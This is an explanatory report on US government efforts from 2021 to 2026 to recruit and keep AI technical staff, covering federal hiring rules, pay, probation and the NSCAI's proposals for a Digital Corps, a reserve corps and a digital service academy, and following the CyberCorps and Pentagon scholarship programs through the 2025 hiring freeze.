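# Proposals to build AI technical talent in the US government, 2021–2026

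## How the US government hires and keeps technical staff

The US federal government employs engineers, data scientists and security researchers who work on artificial intelligence, and since 2021 almost every American report on AI and national security has urged it to employ more of them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, made the case at length in its final report of March 2021. Some later reports propose a new academy or higher pay, while others propose a reserve of outside experts or loans of staff from technology companies. The basic recommendation is nearly always that the government should recruit and keep more people with technical knowledge of AI, and change personnel rules that get in the way.

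Technical staff build or buy AI systems, test and oversee them, and advise officials in a crisis. In October 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked a panel of federal technology chiefs and outside experts what they would do with more technical staff. The answers in GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) ranged from replacing old computer systems and digitizing paper health records to using machine learning in investigations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for testing the most advanced models. Officials would need crisis advice after the theft of a powerful model, for example, or during a cyberattack that AI had accelerated. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued in November 2025 that the government has too few specialists for such an emergency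 and that most of the people it would need work elsewhere.

Two terms recur in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though reports differ on the exact threshold. A low-regret measure is one that has little downside, or brings clear benefits, even if the future it prepares for does not arrive. Hiring an engineer to prepare for AGI would be low-regret if her agency had useful work for her anyway.

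### From job posting to first day

A machine-learning engineer who applies for a federal job is most likely applying to the competitive service, which fills posts through open competition with a formal rating of applicants. About 1.2 million people held such posts in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Congress created the system through the Pendleton Act of 1883 to replace a civil service staffed through party loyalty and personal connections. Much of the procedure still serves that purpose, including the public notice, the written criteria and the ranking that an outsider can check.

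Before a job is advertised, a manager confirms the need for it and files a request. The manager and the human resources office then carry out a job analysis, which lists the job's duties and the skills they require, or approve an existing one. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, sorts jobs into standard occupational series, but these fit new kinds of technical work poorly. A member of GAO's panel said that some digital jobs had no series at all.

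Next the agency posts an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site. OPM's regulations require the announcement to include 18 items, among them the starting pay, how applicants will be rated and how to claim veterans' preference. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of December 2025, announcements for jobs at all but the lowest grades also had to include four essay questions. One asks how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities.

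Once the announcement closes, human resources staff check that each applicant is eligible, which in most cases requires US citizenship, and then assess qualifications. For years the usual tool was a questionnaire on which applicants scored their own skills, often from one to five. An engineer who answered candidly could easily lose to one who exaggerated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that agencies relied solely on such a questionnaire and a résumé review by human resources in 90 percent of competitive announcements open to the public. Congress told OPM in the Chance to Compete Act of 2024 to move agencies to real tests of skill, and since May 2025 OPM has required at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) sets a target of using competency-based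 assessments for 100 percent of positions in 2027, up from about 20 percent in fiscal year 2024.

The agency then ranks the candidates. Under the current system, the "rule of many", it sets a minimum passing score and sends the manager a list of the candidates who meet it. At this stage, veterans' preference generally adds five or ten points to the passing scores of qualifying veterans and some of their relatives, and a manager who wants to pass over one of them for a non-veteran must justify it in writing. If our engineer is not a veteran, she may therefore rank below someone with a lower raw score.

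The manager interviews, checks references and picks someone. Agencies decide for themselves how many people to interview and how often. The engineer then gets a tentative offer, goes through a background check, receives an official offer, gives notice to her employer and reports for work. OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*, an undated guide that predates the recent reforms, allots a maximum number of calendar days to each step:

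| Step | Who is responsible | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the need, file the request, review the job description | Manager, human resources | 3 |
| Job analysis and choice of assessment | Manager, human resources | 5 |
| Write and post the announcement | Human resources | 2 |
| Receive applications | Human resources | 10 |
| Evaluate, rate and rank applicants | Human resources | 15 |
| Send the list of eligible candidates to the manager | Human resources | 1 |
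| Interviews, references, selection | Manager | 15 |
| Tentative offer | Human resources, security office | 3 |
| Start the background investigation | Human resources, security office | 10 |
| Official offer and acceptance | Human resources | 2 |
| Notice period and first day | Human resources | 14 |

These add up to 80 days, which is also OPM's target for 2026 and 2027. The actual average in fiscal year 2024 was 101 days, the source of the usual figure of "about 100 days". The Federation of American Scientists splits the 101 days into 55 from the manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day at work. OPM's model allows 54 days up to the tentative offer and 26 after it, so agencies run close to schedule until the candidate accepts and lose about three weeks afterwards. If the Federation counted from the official offer, the overrun after acceptance is even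 larger. Better tests and quicker ranking would do little to reduce that part of the delay.

The average covers all federal jobs, and technical hires can take much longer. One member of GAO's panel said that onboarding took nine months on average and that a recent hire for a senior digital post had taken 19. These figures are one official's account from 2021 and may not be typical. Work with classified material also requires a security clearance, which takes two to six months or more for an average new hire, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

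### Other ways in

Agencies can also hire through the excepted service, which consists of federal jobs that Congress, the President or OPM has exempted from the standard competitive process. People in these jobs are still federal employees, but agencies have more freedom in choosing them, and the rules on dismissal differ.

Schedule A is an excepted-service hiring authority for jobs where ordinary examining is impractical. Agencies that use it can skip rating and ranking applicants. OPM chose it for the US Tech Force, a program of one- and two-year technical fellowships.

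Direct hire authority works inside the competitive service. When OPM finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, an agency can advertise a job and appoint any qualified applicant without ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference. The person hired can hold the same kind of permanent post as someone hired through full competition.

A term appointment is a federal job with an end date, typically one to four years away. It suits project work and lets an engineer try government without committing to it. One official on GAO's panel complained that people served out their terms and then left for better-paid jobs in industry.

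An IPA assignment, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, is a temporary loan of staff. Universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits can lend people, and the two sides can share the cost. For-profit companies, including those that build the most advanced AI models, cannot take part.

Agencies can use expert and consultant appointments to get temporary or occasional advice from outside specialists, including people in those companies. However, the Institute for Law & AI points out that appointees may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do, so a consultant could not join an existing testing team as an additional tester.

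A Special Government Employee (SGE) is someone who serves for at most 130 days in a year under modified ethics rules. SGE is a status under conflict-of-interest law, so the agency still needs a separate authority to appoint the person. A common example is an outside consultant who works a few days a month.

These routes save less time than their descriptions suggest. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Schedule A could in theory work very quickly, since the law requires so few steps. But a few months earlier it had found that Schedule A, IPA and consultant appointments routinely take three to six months in practice, which is no better than the average for full competition. OPM's model suggests part of the reason. Rating, ranking and issuing the list take up 16 of its 80 days, so an agency that skips them saves about two weeks and still has to get through the request, the interviews, the background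 check and the notice period. In addition, 26 percent of hiring managers were unaware of the flexibilities open to them in fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Pay

The standard pay scale for white-collar federal staff is the General Schedule (GS). It has 15 grades, each with ten steps, and employees move up the steps mainly with time served. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS* starts at $22,584 for the lowest step of GS-1. A locality supplement adds to this base pay and varies with local labor costs.

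The law caps the total at the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists that rate as $197,200. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, for example, covers its staff around Dallas. GS-15, the top grade, starts there at $160,836 and rises by about $5,360 a step until it reaches the cap at step 8. Steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200, although step 10 would pay roughly $209,000 without the cap. The most senior technical specialists therefore stop getting step raises before they reach the end of the scale, unless they hold a post that Congress has placed under special pay rules.

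Members of GAO's panel said that federal pay for digital staff was not competitive with industry. Two of them gave GS-9 as the lowest grade for such staff in 2021, and in Dallas that grade now starts at $67,100. This was the judgment of people who do the hiring. They gave no industry salaries for comparison, so the size of the gap remains unclear. They also said that agencies on the ordinary pay scale lose staff to agencies that can pay more.

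### Probation

New federal employees lack full job protection at first. In the competitive service, they serve a one-year probationary period. In the excepted service, they serve a trial period, which lasts two years for most people and one year for those with veterans' preference. An engineer without veterans' preference who takes a two-year excepted appointment is therefore on trial for the whole appointment. Someone who finishes a trial period, leaves government for more than 30 days and returns to a different type of excepted job has to start a new trial period.

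Until April 2025, a federal employee whose agency did nothing became permanent at the end of the probationary period. Under an executive order President Trump issued that month, the job ends unless the agency head or a delegate certifies in writing, during the last 30 days of the period, that keeping the employee would benefit the federal service. Ezell (2025), then acting director of OPM, told agencies in *Initial Guidance on President Trump's Executive Order Strengthening Probationary Periods* that they could let people go for reasons unrelated to performance or conduct, such as operational needs. Agencies also no longer had to tell dismissed employees what had been wrong with their work.

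Employees dismissed during a probationary or trial period have limited grounds for appeal. OPM is taking over these appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employment disputes, according to its August implementation guide (OPM, 2026). For dismissals from September 2, 2026, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* lists the permitted grounds: discrimination over party politics or marital status, and failure to follow set procedures when the reason for dismissal predates the appointment. A first-year engineer in the competitive service can appeal on those grounds. An engineer serving a trial period under Schedule A cannot appeal to OPM, but can still take a claim of racial or sex discrimination, for example, to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

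All this makes recent hires the easiest federal employees to dismiss, whatever their skills. Many also quit in their first year. The Federation of American Scientists counted 33,802 civil servants who did so in fiscal year 2023.

### Staffing ceilings

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, manages agency employment by allocating full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year. GAO's panel warned that an agency at its limit cannot add staff even if its budget grows, and has to turn to contractors. Contractors can write software, but the panel's members did not want them handling data security, privacy or risk management. One member observed that contractors keep strictly to the tasks in their contract, while employees can take on whatever the agency needs.

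The White House can tighten these limits quickly. On January 20, 2025, President Trump froze civilian hiring, with exceptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. In February he ordered a plan to limit agencies to one hire for every four departures. Under that ratio, an agency without an exception would have to lose forty people before it could hire ten machine-learning engineers. After two extensions, the freeze lasted until October 15, 2025.

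Case-by-case approval took its place. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), each agency now has a committee of senior leaders that approves all hiring decisions and an annual plan that steers new career appointments toward the most critical work. Agencies update the plan every quarter. OPM's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, issued on July 30, 2026, tells agencies to reserve posts and budget for technology and early-career hires. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* reported that plans for fiscal year 2027 were due on September 30, had to specifically cover AI and cybersecurity recruitment, and had to allot at least 33 percent of external hires to people early in their careers.

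A reserved post does not guarantee that the agency can use the person in it. One official told GAO that an agency had filled a set of AI jobs through ordinary civil service hiring before its computing environment or projects were ready. Most of the new staff left because they did not have enough relevant work.

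## The 2021 AI commission's plan for government talent

The NSCAI thought that experiences like that one did more than low pay to keep engineers out of government. Its 15 members came from technology, business, universities and national security. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the technical infrastructure to move AI from small experiments into operations. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the shortage of people the "single greatest inhibitor" to buying, building and fielding AI for national security. They wrote that a few extra posts for Silicon Valley technologists would not fix the shortage, and that the government had to build new sources of talent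 from scratch.

### Pay or the work itself

*Technical Talent in Government*, NSCAI's summary of its chapter on the subject, acknowledged that the government pays less than industry, hires slowly and takes too long over security clearances. But it said the biggest obstacle to recruiting "is not compensation". It said technologists believed, too often correctly, that a government job would not let them do meaningful work with modern tools in a fast-moving field. If so, higher pay alone would bring in engineers who leave once they find out what the job is like.

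The evidence for this ranking is thin. To support it, the summary cites only conversations that the commission's staff had in May 2019 with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon. Both groups knew the problem first-hand, but both were defense bodies, and the conversations took place almost two years before the final report. The claim needs evidence such as a survey of engineers who had turned down federal jobs, and the summary cites none.

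Schmidt told a joint House hearing in March 2021 that the people he had talked to "did not fundamentally leave for money", Federal News Network reported. He said they left because they could not do the work they wanted to do well in government. His account was about why people quit, whereas the commission's claim was about why they don't come. Everyone in Schmidt's sample had already accepted a government salary, so the sample left out engineers who looked at the federal pay tables and never applied.

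The commission also talked to hundreds of government officials. According to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, commissioner Mignon Clyburn said these officials consistently reported that the government did not have enough digital talent. That is decent evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show which causes matter most. GAO's panel later that year supported both sides, with complaints about pay and about the lack of relevant work.

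The commission reported more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in the United States in 2020, against 71,000 new computer science graduates a year, which makes it harder to play down pay. The figures came from Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science education, and the comparison exaggerates the gap because people with other degrees and people changing jobs fill many of the openings. Still, if programmers are even half as scarce as the figures suggest, employers will compete for them on pay, and an employer with a legal cap on salaries will often lose. The engineer I described in the hiring process would probably consider the salary when deciding whether to apply and the work when deciding whether to stay.

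### The case against relying on contractors

The commissioners rejected the view that the government should manage projects and data but outsource all development. They argued that an agency that relies solely on contractors eventually understands the technology too poorly to make good purchases without their help. Suppose an agency wants software that picks out suspicious cargo. Someone has to specify what the software must do, work out which bids are technically credible, test the product and decide whether its mistakes come from bad data or a bad model. If no employee can do this, the agency has to ask a contractor, who may be the seller or may hope to win the next contract.

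The best counterargument is that the expertise is in industry and is likely to stay there. The Future of Defense Task Force (2022), a bipartisan group from the House Armed Services Committee, noted that the private sector now leads the government in research and development investment. A government team that tries to compete may well build something worse and finish it later. Even the commissioners accepted part of this argument. Clyburn told the House that the Defense Department was unlikely to develop expertise fast enough on its own. According to Federal News Network, another commissioner, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told reporters that the government needed universities, defense contractors, technology companies and small businesses. On this view, an agency needs a few very good buyers and can hire contractors for the rest, including technical advice from a firm that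 has agreed not to bid.

The government already uses contractor-run research organizations, called federally funded research and development centers, to meet long-term needs that neither agency staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) counted 42 of these centers and encouraged the Defense Department and other agencies to draw on their AI expertise.

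The dispute is narrower than it first looks. The commission objected to total reliance on contractors, and the case for outsourcing is strongest against agencies building most of their own AI, which the commission did not demand. An official who receives advice from a research center still has to be able to judge whether it is good. This is a sound argument for a technical core in any agency that buys a lot of AI, with enough hands-on work to keep its skills current, but it does not settle how big the core should be.

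### The Digital Corps

The commission grouped its proposals into four categories: organize, recruit, build and employ. Under "organize," departments and some agencies would each set up a Digital Corps. An agency that needed a machine-learning engineer, for example, would create a post, called a billet, and direct the engineer's daily work. The corps would set the qualifications for the post, recruit and train the engineer, manage her career and move her to other posts.

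The commissioners took the idea from the Army Medical Corps, which has its own personnel system because doctors do not fit the Army's usual one. The Defense Department has plenty of experience with such arrangements, and IDA, a research center that works for the Pentagon, has pointed to the department's experience with specialists in nuclear weapons, nuclear propulsion, space, medicine and law. The comparison with doctors is weaker on credentials. AI engineers have no equivalent of a medical license, so each corps would have had to develop its own certifications.

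Congress did not create the Digital Corps. The closest thing operating today is probably the US Tech Force. It had brought in about 500 engineers by November 2026, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). The Defense Department hires through it, and OPM's job listing *Mission Engineer* calls it an "elite corps". But Tech Force members serve for only a year or two, while the Digital Corps was supposed to manage whole careers.

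### The civilian reserve

Under "recruit", the commission proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps of technologists who would work for the government part-time. Members would be Special Government Employees attached to an agency's Digital Corps. They would work at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers, matching a military reservist's traditional commitment of one weekend a month and two weeks a year. In remarks that WestExec reposted, Work described a five-year term. As an incentive, Clyburn suggested a training fund and scholarships modeled on the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Commission Pushes for Digital Workforce Reform*.

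The commissioners said that part-time staff could not replace full-time ones. Someone who works three days a month can teach a course, sort through data or warn a manager against a bad contract, but would struggle to take responsibility for a system that runs every day.

Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, turned the idea into a bill in July 2021. Their *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021) placed the reserve in the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, rather than creating a separate corps in each agency. Reservists would sign up for three years and serve at least 30 days each year. Their regular employers would have to take them back afterwards, as they must for military reservists.

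The bill capped reservists' pay at $10,000 a year, or about $333 a day for someone who served the minimum. At that rate, a working year of 260 days would pay about $87,000, a little more than half the current starting salary for a GS-15 around Dallas. A reservist who refused an assignment would lose her place and, unless the agency made an exception, pay a fine equal to the cost of any training the government had bought her plus the pay she would have earned by finishing her term. For someone who dropped out before serving a day, the pay portion alone could reach $30,000. The sponsors were in effect relying on the commission's view that money mattered less than the work, but the fine gave people a reason not to sign up.

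The bill had 11 cosponsors, eight of them Democrats, according to ProPublica's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021), but it did not advance beyond the House Oversight Committee. Office of Rep. Robin Kelly's *Representatives Robin Kelly, Tony Gonzales Introduce Bill* (2023) announced a second attempt in January 2023, and Gonzales introduced a third version that June with six cosponsors. Neither he nor any of them sat on the committee that had to consider the bill first, according to a specialist blog post, Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3855 Introduced* (2023). None of the three versions became law, though a narrower reserve, for AI emergencies, has since been proposed.

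### Hiring rules and recruiting officers

The commission had more success with hiring, and some of it came before the final report. Its members had decided to publish recommendations quarterly so that Congress could use them in the annual defense bill. The March 2020 batch contained 15 workforce proposals. One would have let agencies judge applicants by a portfolio of work instead of a résumé, and another would have added computational thinking to the aptitude test for military recruits. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, proposed a package of the commission's recommendations when the House Armed Services Committee considered the bill, according to a July 2020 amendment log (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020).

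The defense act for fiscal 2021 included 13 of the commission's recommendations, most of them meant to strengthen the science and engineering workforce, Federal News Network reported. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) describes several provisions that resemble the March 2020 proposals. Section 1751, for example, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to review how the department used direct hiring for AI, data science and software staff. New guidance was to make leaders more responsible for the results of civilian hiring, much as the commission had asked.

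Congress adopted other recommendations in weaker form, so a count of adopted recommendations is a poor measure of how much of the commission's advice survived. The commission wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to report to the Secretary of Defense, but Congress chose the Deputy Secretary. The commission also wanted a steering committee on emerging technology with a senior intelligence official as one of its three chairs. Congress allowed, but did not require, a committee of defense officials, and set it to end on October 1, 2024.

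The final report also called for digital recruiting offices in the agencies and military services. Bill Sponsor lists a 2021 House bill with a section on "Digital expertise recruiting offices". The fiscal 2022 defense act instead created a single position, a chief digital recruiting officer for the Defense Department's civilian staff. Under *FY2022 NDAA, Section 909*, as recorded in ETO AGORA's archive of AI laws, this officer had to find out which digital skills the department lacked, recruit people who had them, help train human resources staff to use existing faster hiring routes, and brief Congress every year. The department had until late September 2022 to designate someone and had to provide enough staff and money, though Congress specified no amount. The requirement expired on September 30, 2025.

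In March 2022 the Future of Defense Task Force listed the new post among Congress's notable achievements. The deadline was still six months away and there was no recruiting record to judge, so the task force could only have been praising the law. It also called many of the efforts to improve the talent supply "scattershot".

The fiscal 2020 defense act provided that the Secretary of Defense "may appoint" a civilian official for digital talent, as the Defense Innovation Board noted at the time. Almost four years after the commission's report, the fiscal 2025 act replaced that option with a requirement to appoint a Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer by April 30, 2025. The officer's first task is to "fully define and identify" the department's AI workforce, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221*. The act also gave the Secretary 240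 days to tell Congress which positions belonged to that workforce.

These laws establish a duty to fill the posts. They are not evidence that anyone took the job or hired an engineer.

### Career fields and tools

The commissioners thought recruiting would not be enough because the country had too few AI specialists. Under "build," they proposed a Digital Service Academy, a university that would train civilians for federal service.

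"Employ" dealt with what happened to technical staff after they joined. Clyburn told the House that military specialists' inability to spend a career in digital work was "arguably the single most important issue impeding modernization". The commission wanted the armed services to create career fields in software, data science and AI, with a specialist track alongside the management one, so that good engineers could be promoted without giving up engineering. For civilians it proposed new occupational series in software development, software engineering, knowledge management, data science and AI. A job's qualification requirements depend on its series, and career ladders often follow it.

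OPM's *Position Classification Flysheet for Data Science Series, 1560* (2021) established the occupational series for data science that December, with machine learning and AI among the relevant skills. The commission deserves little credit, however, because OPM was complying with a 2018 law on the use of evidence in policymaking, according to ExecutiveGov.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OPM a choice between creating an occupational series for AI work and updating an existing one. OPM did not create a new series. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, explained that AI work turns up in many occupations, so agencies could instead add "Artificial Intelligence" in parentheses to an existing job title. The memo reserved the label for jobs that consist mostly of AI work, but the attached questions and answers counted a position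 as AI work if such work took up at least 25 percent of an employee's time.

The government still classifies software developers as information technology specialists. In April 2026, Kupor (2026) sent agencies a new standard for the Information Technology Management series, number 2210, in *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*. The standard lists "Software Developer" and "Data Scientist" as unofficial titles within that series, although data scientists have had their own series since 2021. OPM encourages agencies to advertise jobs under plain titles, so an applicant may see "software developer" in the announcement and "IT Specialist" in their personnel file.

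There is a reasonable case for OPM's approach. Kupor, the agency's director, argued that IT skills often change faster than classification rules can, and a detailed AI series from 2021 would look dated by now. But the approach leaves AI specialists without the separate career ladder the commission wanted. OPM has also been reducing the number of series. Government Executive (2026) reported that in April 2026 the agency merged 115 series it considered obsolete or redundant, affecting about 5,000 employees. On November 30, Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported the start of a review that will eventually cover more than 600 series. The review could still lead to an AI or software series.

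The last part of "employ" was access to modern software, open-source libraries, well-organized data and shared computing. By the commission's own diagnosis, engineers stayed away from jobs that lacked these things, so this part should have come near the top. None of the personnel measures above supplies them. Congress can create a recruiting officer with a page of legislation, but getting a current machine-learning library onto a restricted government network takes money and security approvals, and someone has to repeat the work when the library changes.

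The academy aside, this is where the main proposals stood in December 2026:

| Proposed | Enacted | Funded | Operating today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Corps in departments and agencies | No | No | No; the US Tech Force offers short terms, not careers |
| National Reserve Digital Corps | No; three House bills failed, in 2021 and 2023 | No; the 2021 bill would have authorized $30 million | No |
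| More responsibility for leaders in direct hiring | Yes, for the Defense Department: section 1751, fiscal 2021 act | A review of guidance, with no program to fund | One-time review, due within 180 days |
| Digital recruiting offices | In part: one Defense Department officer, section 909, fiscal 2022 act | The law required enough resources but named no sum | Mandate expired September 30, 2025 |
| Successor to that officer (Congress's own addition) | Yes: section 221, fiscal 2025 act | No sum in the section | Appointment unconfirmed; the law provides for the post until September 30, 2030 |
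| Data science job series | Yes, by OPM in December 2021, under a 2018 law | No program to fund | Yes |
| AI job series | In part: a 2020 law allowed OPM to update an existing series instead | No program to fund | No; agencies add "Artificial Intelligence" to other job titles |
| Software job series | No | No program to fund | No; OPM lists developers under series 2210 |

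## A digital service academy and scholarships tied to federal service

In July 2020 and again in its final report, the NSCAI proposed addressing the shortage of specialists with a US Digital Service Academy, a new federal university that would train civilians for technical jobs across the government. Students would pay no tuition and would owe five years of government work after graduating. Congress set up a Pentagon scholarship instead. In 2025, holders of that scholarship and of an older one called CyberCorps faced a federal hiring freeze when they graduated.

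### The commission's design

NSCAI modeled its proposed digital service academy on the five military academies. It wanted a new independent agency to run the academy as an accredited university with both public and private funding. A board of officials from several agencies would decide which skills the government needed, with advice from technology leaders in companies and universities. The commission asked Congress for $40 million over two years to lay the groundwork, Federal News Network reported in 2020.

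Students would spend four years on a degree in a field such as AI, software engineering, cybersecurity or computational biology, with internships at federal agencies and technology companies. Their security clearance process would begin at least two years before graduation, and job placement would take place in their final year. Graduates would start at GS-7 and rise to GS-11 during their five years of service. The commission planned a first class of about 500.

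GS-7 is a low starting grade for this work, below the GS-9 minimum that two members of GAO's panel gave. The service obligation would have made GS-7 workable, since graduates who owed five years could not easily leave early for a better salary. It would also have postponed the pay problem until the obligation ended, when graduates would have five years' experience and be more valuable to employers in industry.

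The commissioners considered using a network of existing universities. According to Federal News Network, they decided that a network would overlap with CyberCorps, which has paid for cybersecurity degrees in return for government work since 2000. Commissioner José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, said the main reason for a single new university was the leadership culture that students could develop there. She thought a network would not quite produce that culture, and that the government needed a constantly renewed corps of leaders.

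This argument is weaker for civilians than for soldiers. Nearly all West Point graduates join the Army, where a shared culture can shape the whole organization. The digital academy's graduates would have worked across every department, with a few in each office. Commissioner Mignon Clyburn gave the House another reason for the academy in September 2020, when she said that existing programs would not bring in enough people, according to MeriTalk. But that would justify enlarging CyberCorps, which the commission also favored, as much as building a campus.

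### What federal technology chiefs thought of it

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on military personnel, asked GAO to find out what federal technology leaders thought. In response, GAO held the panel discussed earlier, a half-day online meeting on October 13, 2021. Of its 15 members, 12 worked for federal agencies, including the Treasury, the Agriculture Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Four of the 12 came from the Department of Health and Human Services or bodies within it. The other three came from New York University and two nonprofits, the Data Foundation and the Partnership for Public Service.

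Nobody at the meeting came from the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, although the NSCAI's talent chapter was largely about them. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers. The discussion is useful as the considered opinion of people who hire technical staff in civilian agencies, but it cannot show how common their problems are.

The members told GAO that an academy could help supply agencies with technical staff, but that master's graduates might suit agencies better than bachelor's graduates because agencies needed people who could lead projects and manage data. One option was a combined bachelor's and master's program lasting four to five years. The members also wanted students to learn how government works, including how agencies negotiate data-sharing agreements with each other. One member said that AI work depends on data management and data governance, and that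 people with these skills were especially hard to hire.

The panel members worried more about what would happen after graduation. One member's agency had more than 2,000 open positions that called for digital skills, enough for four classes from the academy. But the panel also warned, as described earlier, about staffing ceilings and about onboarding that took nine months on average at one agency, and its members said that outdated technology limited what skilled staff could do. New graduates would also need experienced employees to train them, and members said that heavy use of contractors left too few. Existing staff might also resist the changes that newcomers bring.

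At one agency, AI hires left because they had too little relevant work. Academy graduates in the same position would have had to wait out their service obligation or break it. Members therefore said that agencies should estimate each year how many graduates they could absorb, and GAO reported that the right size for an academy needed further analysis.

GAO summarized what the panel's members said and made no recommendation of its own. IEEE-USA, the American arm of an engineers' professional association, later overstated this by writing that GAO had endorsed the academy.

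### The scholarship that Congress enacted

Gillibrand and Mike Rogers, then the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had backed a government-funded civilian university for cyber and technology work. By December 2022 they had dropped the plan for a campus, according to Government Executive's *Gillibrand Ditches Military-Services Style Cyber Academy Idea for DOD Scholarship Program* (2022). Section 1535 of the fiscal 2023 defense act, which became law that month, required the Secretary of Defense to establish a "Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy". AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1535* (2022) describes it as a scholarship for students in critical fields such as AI. The Pentagon now calls it the Cyber Service Academy, and its students earn their degrees at existing universities.

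| | Proposed academy | Pentagon's Cyber Service Academy | CyberCorps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where students study | One new federal university | Existing universities with a federal cybersecurity designation | About 100 existing universities |
| What the government pays for | A four-year degree | Up to five years of study | One to three years of study |
| Service owed | Five years | One year for each year of support | Equal to the length of the scholarship |
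| Employer | Any federal department or agency | The Defense Department | Mostly federal agencies, with some state, local and tribal governments |
| Size | First class of about 500 | Sponsors hoped for up to 500 graduates a year | More than 600 students in April 2026 |

A scholarship has advantages over a campus. It needs no buildings or accreditation, it can support students already partway through a degree, and Congress can expand or shrink it from year to year. But it does not provide the leadership culture Griffiths described. The law also left out civilian agencies, so those whose technology chiefs had advised GAO would get none of the graduates. And a student who receives two years of support owes two years of work, so the Pentagon may have to replace her just as she becomes good at the job.

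Scholarships are also expensive. In a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), she and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote that the Pentagon budgets more than $100,000 a year for each one. If each student received two years of support, producing 500 graduates a year would mean funding 1,000 students at a time, at more than $100 million a year. IEEE-USA expected the Pentagon to move slowly until Congress appropriated the money.

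### Scholars without jobs

CyberCorps had been offering students scholarships in return for government service for two decades, so its record is the best guide to how an academy's graduates might have fared. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants to universities, which choose the students, and OPM helps place them. Each scholar completes a ten-week summer internship with a government agency. After graduating, scholars have 18 months to find a qualifying government job, and work for a government contractor does not count. If they miss the deadline, the scholarship becomes a loan that they must repay in full, under standards that NSF (2023) set in a federal rule.

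Until 2025 few people worried about the deadline. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide, told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that finding a job "wasn't really a concern". The internships let students and agencies try each other out. Mark Montgomery, who worked on the law behind the program, said that scholars also had their clearances processed early. But professors who run CyberCorps on their campuses told CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the government should deal with clearance waits and uncertain hiring. CSET recommended that scholars start the clearance process before graduation and get a specific hiring preference.

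The government-wide hiring freeze began in January 2025, part of wider cuts to the federal workforce. From February, the Defense Contract Management Agency, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the agencies that withdrew job offers to CyberCorps scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. Some scholars had interned at one agency for several terms, but the managers who might have hired them left or lost their jobs. In August the program's administrators canceled the annual January career fair and told students to expect one in October, which never took place.

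In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, scholars described a September job fair where some agencies had no openings and most of the jobs would not have counted toward their service. A July email from the program had advised them to "get creative" in their search. The students were anonymous and had reason to be angry, so their accounts may not be typical. But Route Fifty's account rests partly on nearly a dozen emails, and about 250 scholars had organized to seek relief. One master's student at Indiana University, who already owed more than $100,000 for a first degree, faced another $150,000 in debt.

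The Pentagon's scholars had the same problem. The department's civilian hiring freeze, dated February 28, 2025, covered the National Security Agency (NSA), which administers the Cyber Service Academy. The department had paid to train the program's graduates, but the freeze kept them from taking permanent jobs there. On May 14, Gillibrand and Rounds asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to exempt the graduates, pointing out that the Pentagon was trying to fill 28,000 military and civilian cyber roles.

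The contract puts nearly all of this risk on the student. A scholar who loses a federal offer can take a job at a company, as any other applicant can, but her 18-month deadline for finding a qualifying post keeps running while she works there. A scholar who graduated in May 2025 had until November 2026 to find one, and the government-wide hiring freeze was in effect for the first five of those months.

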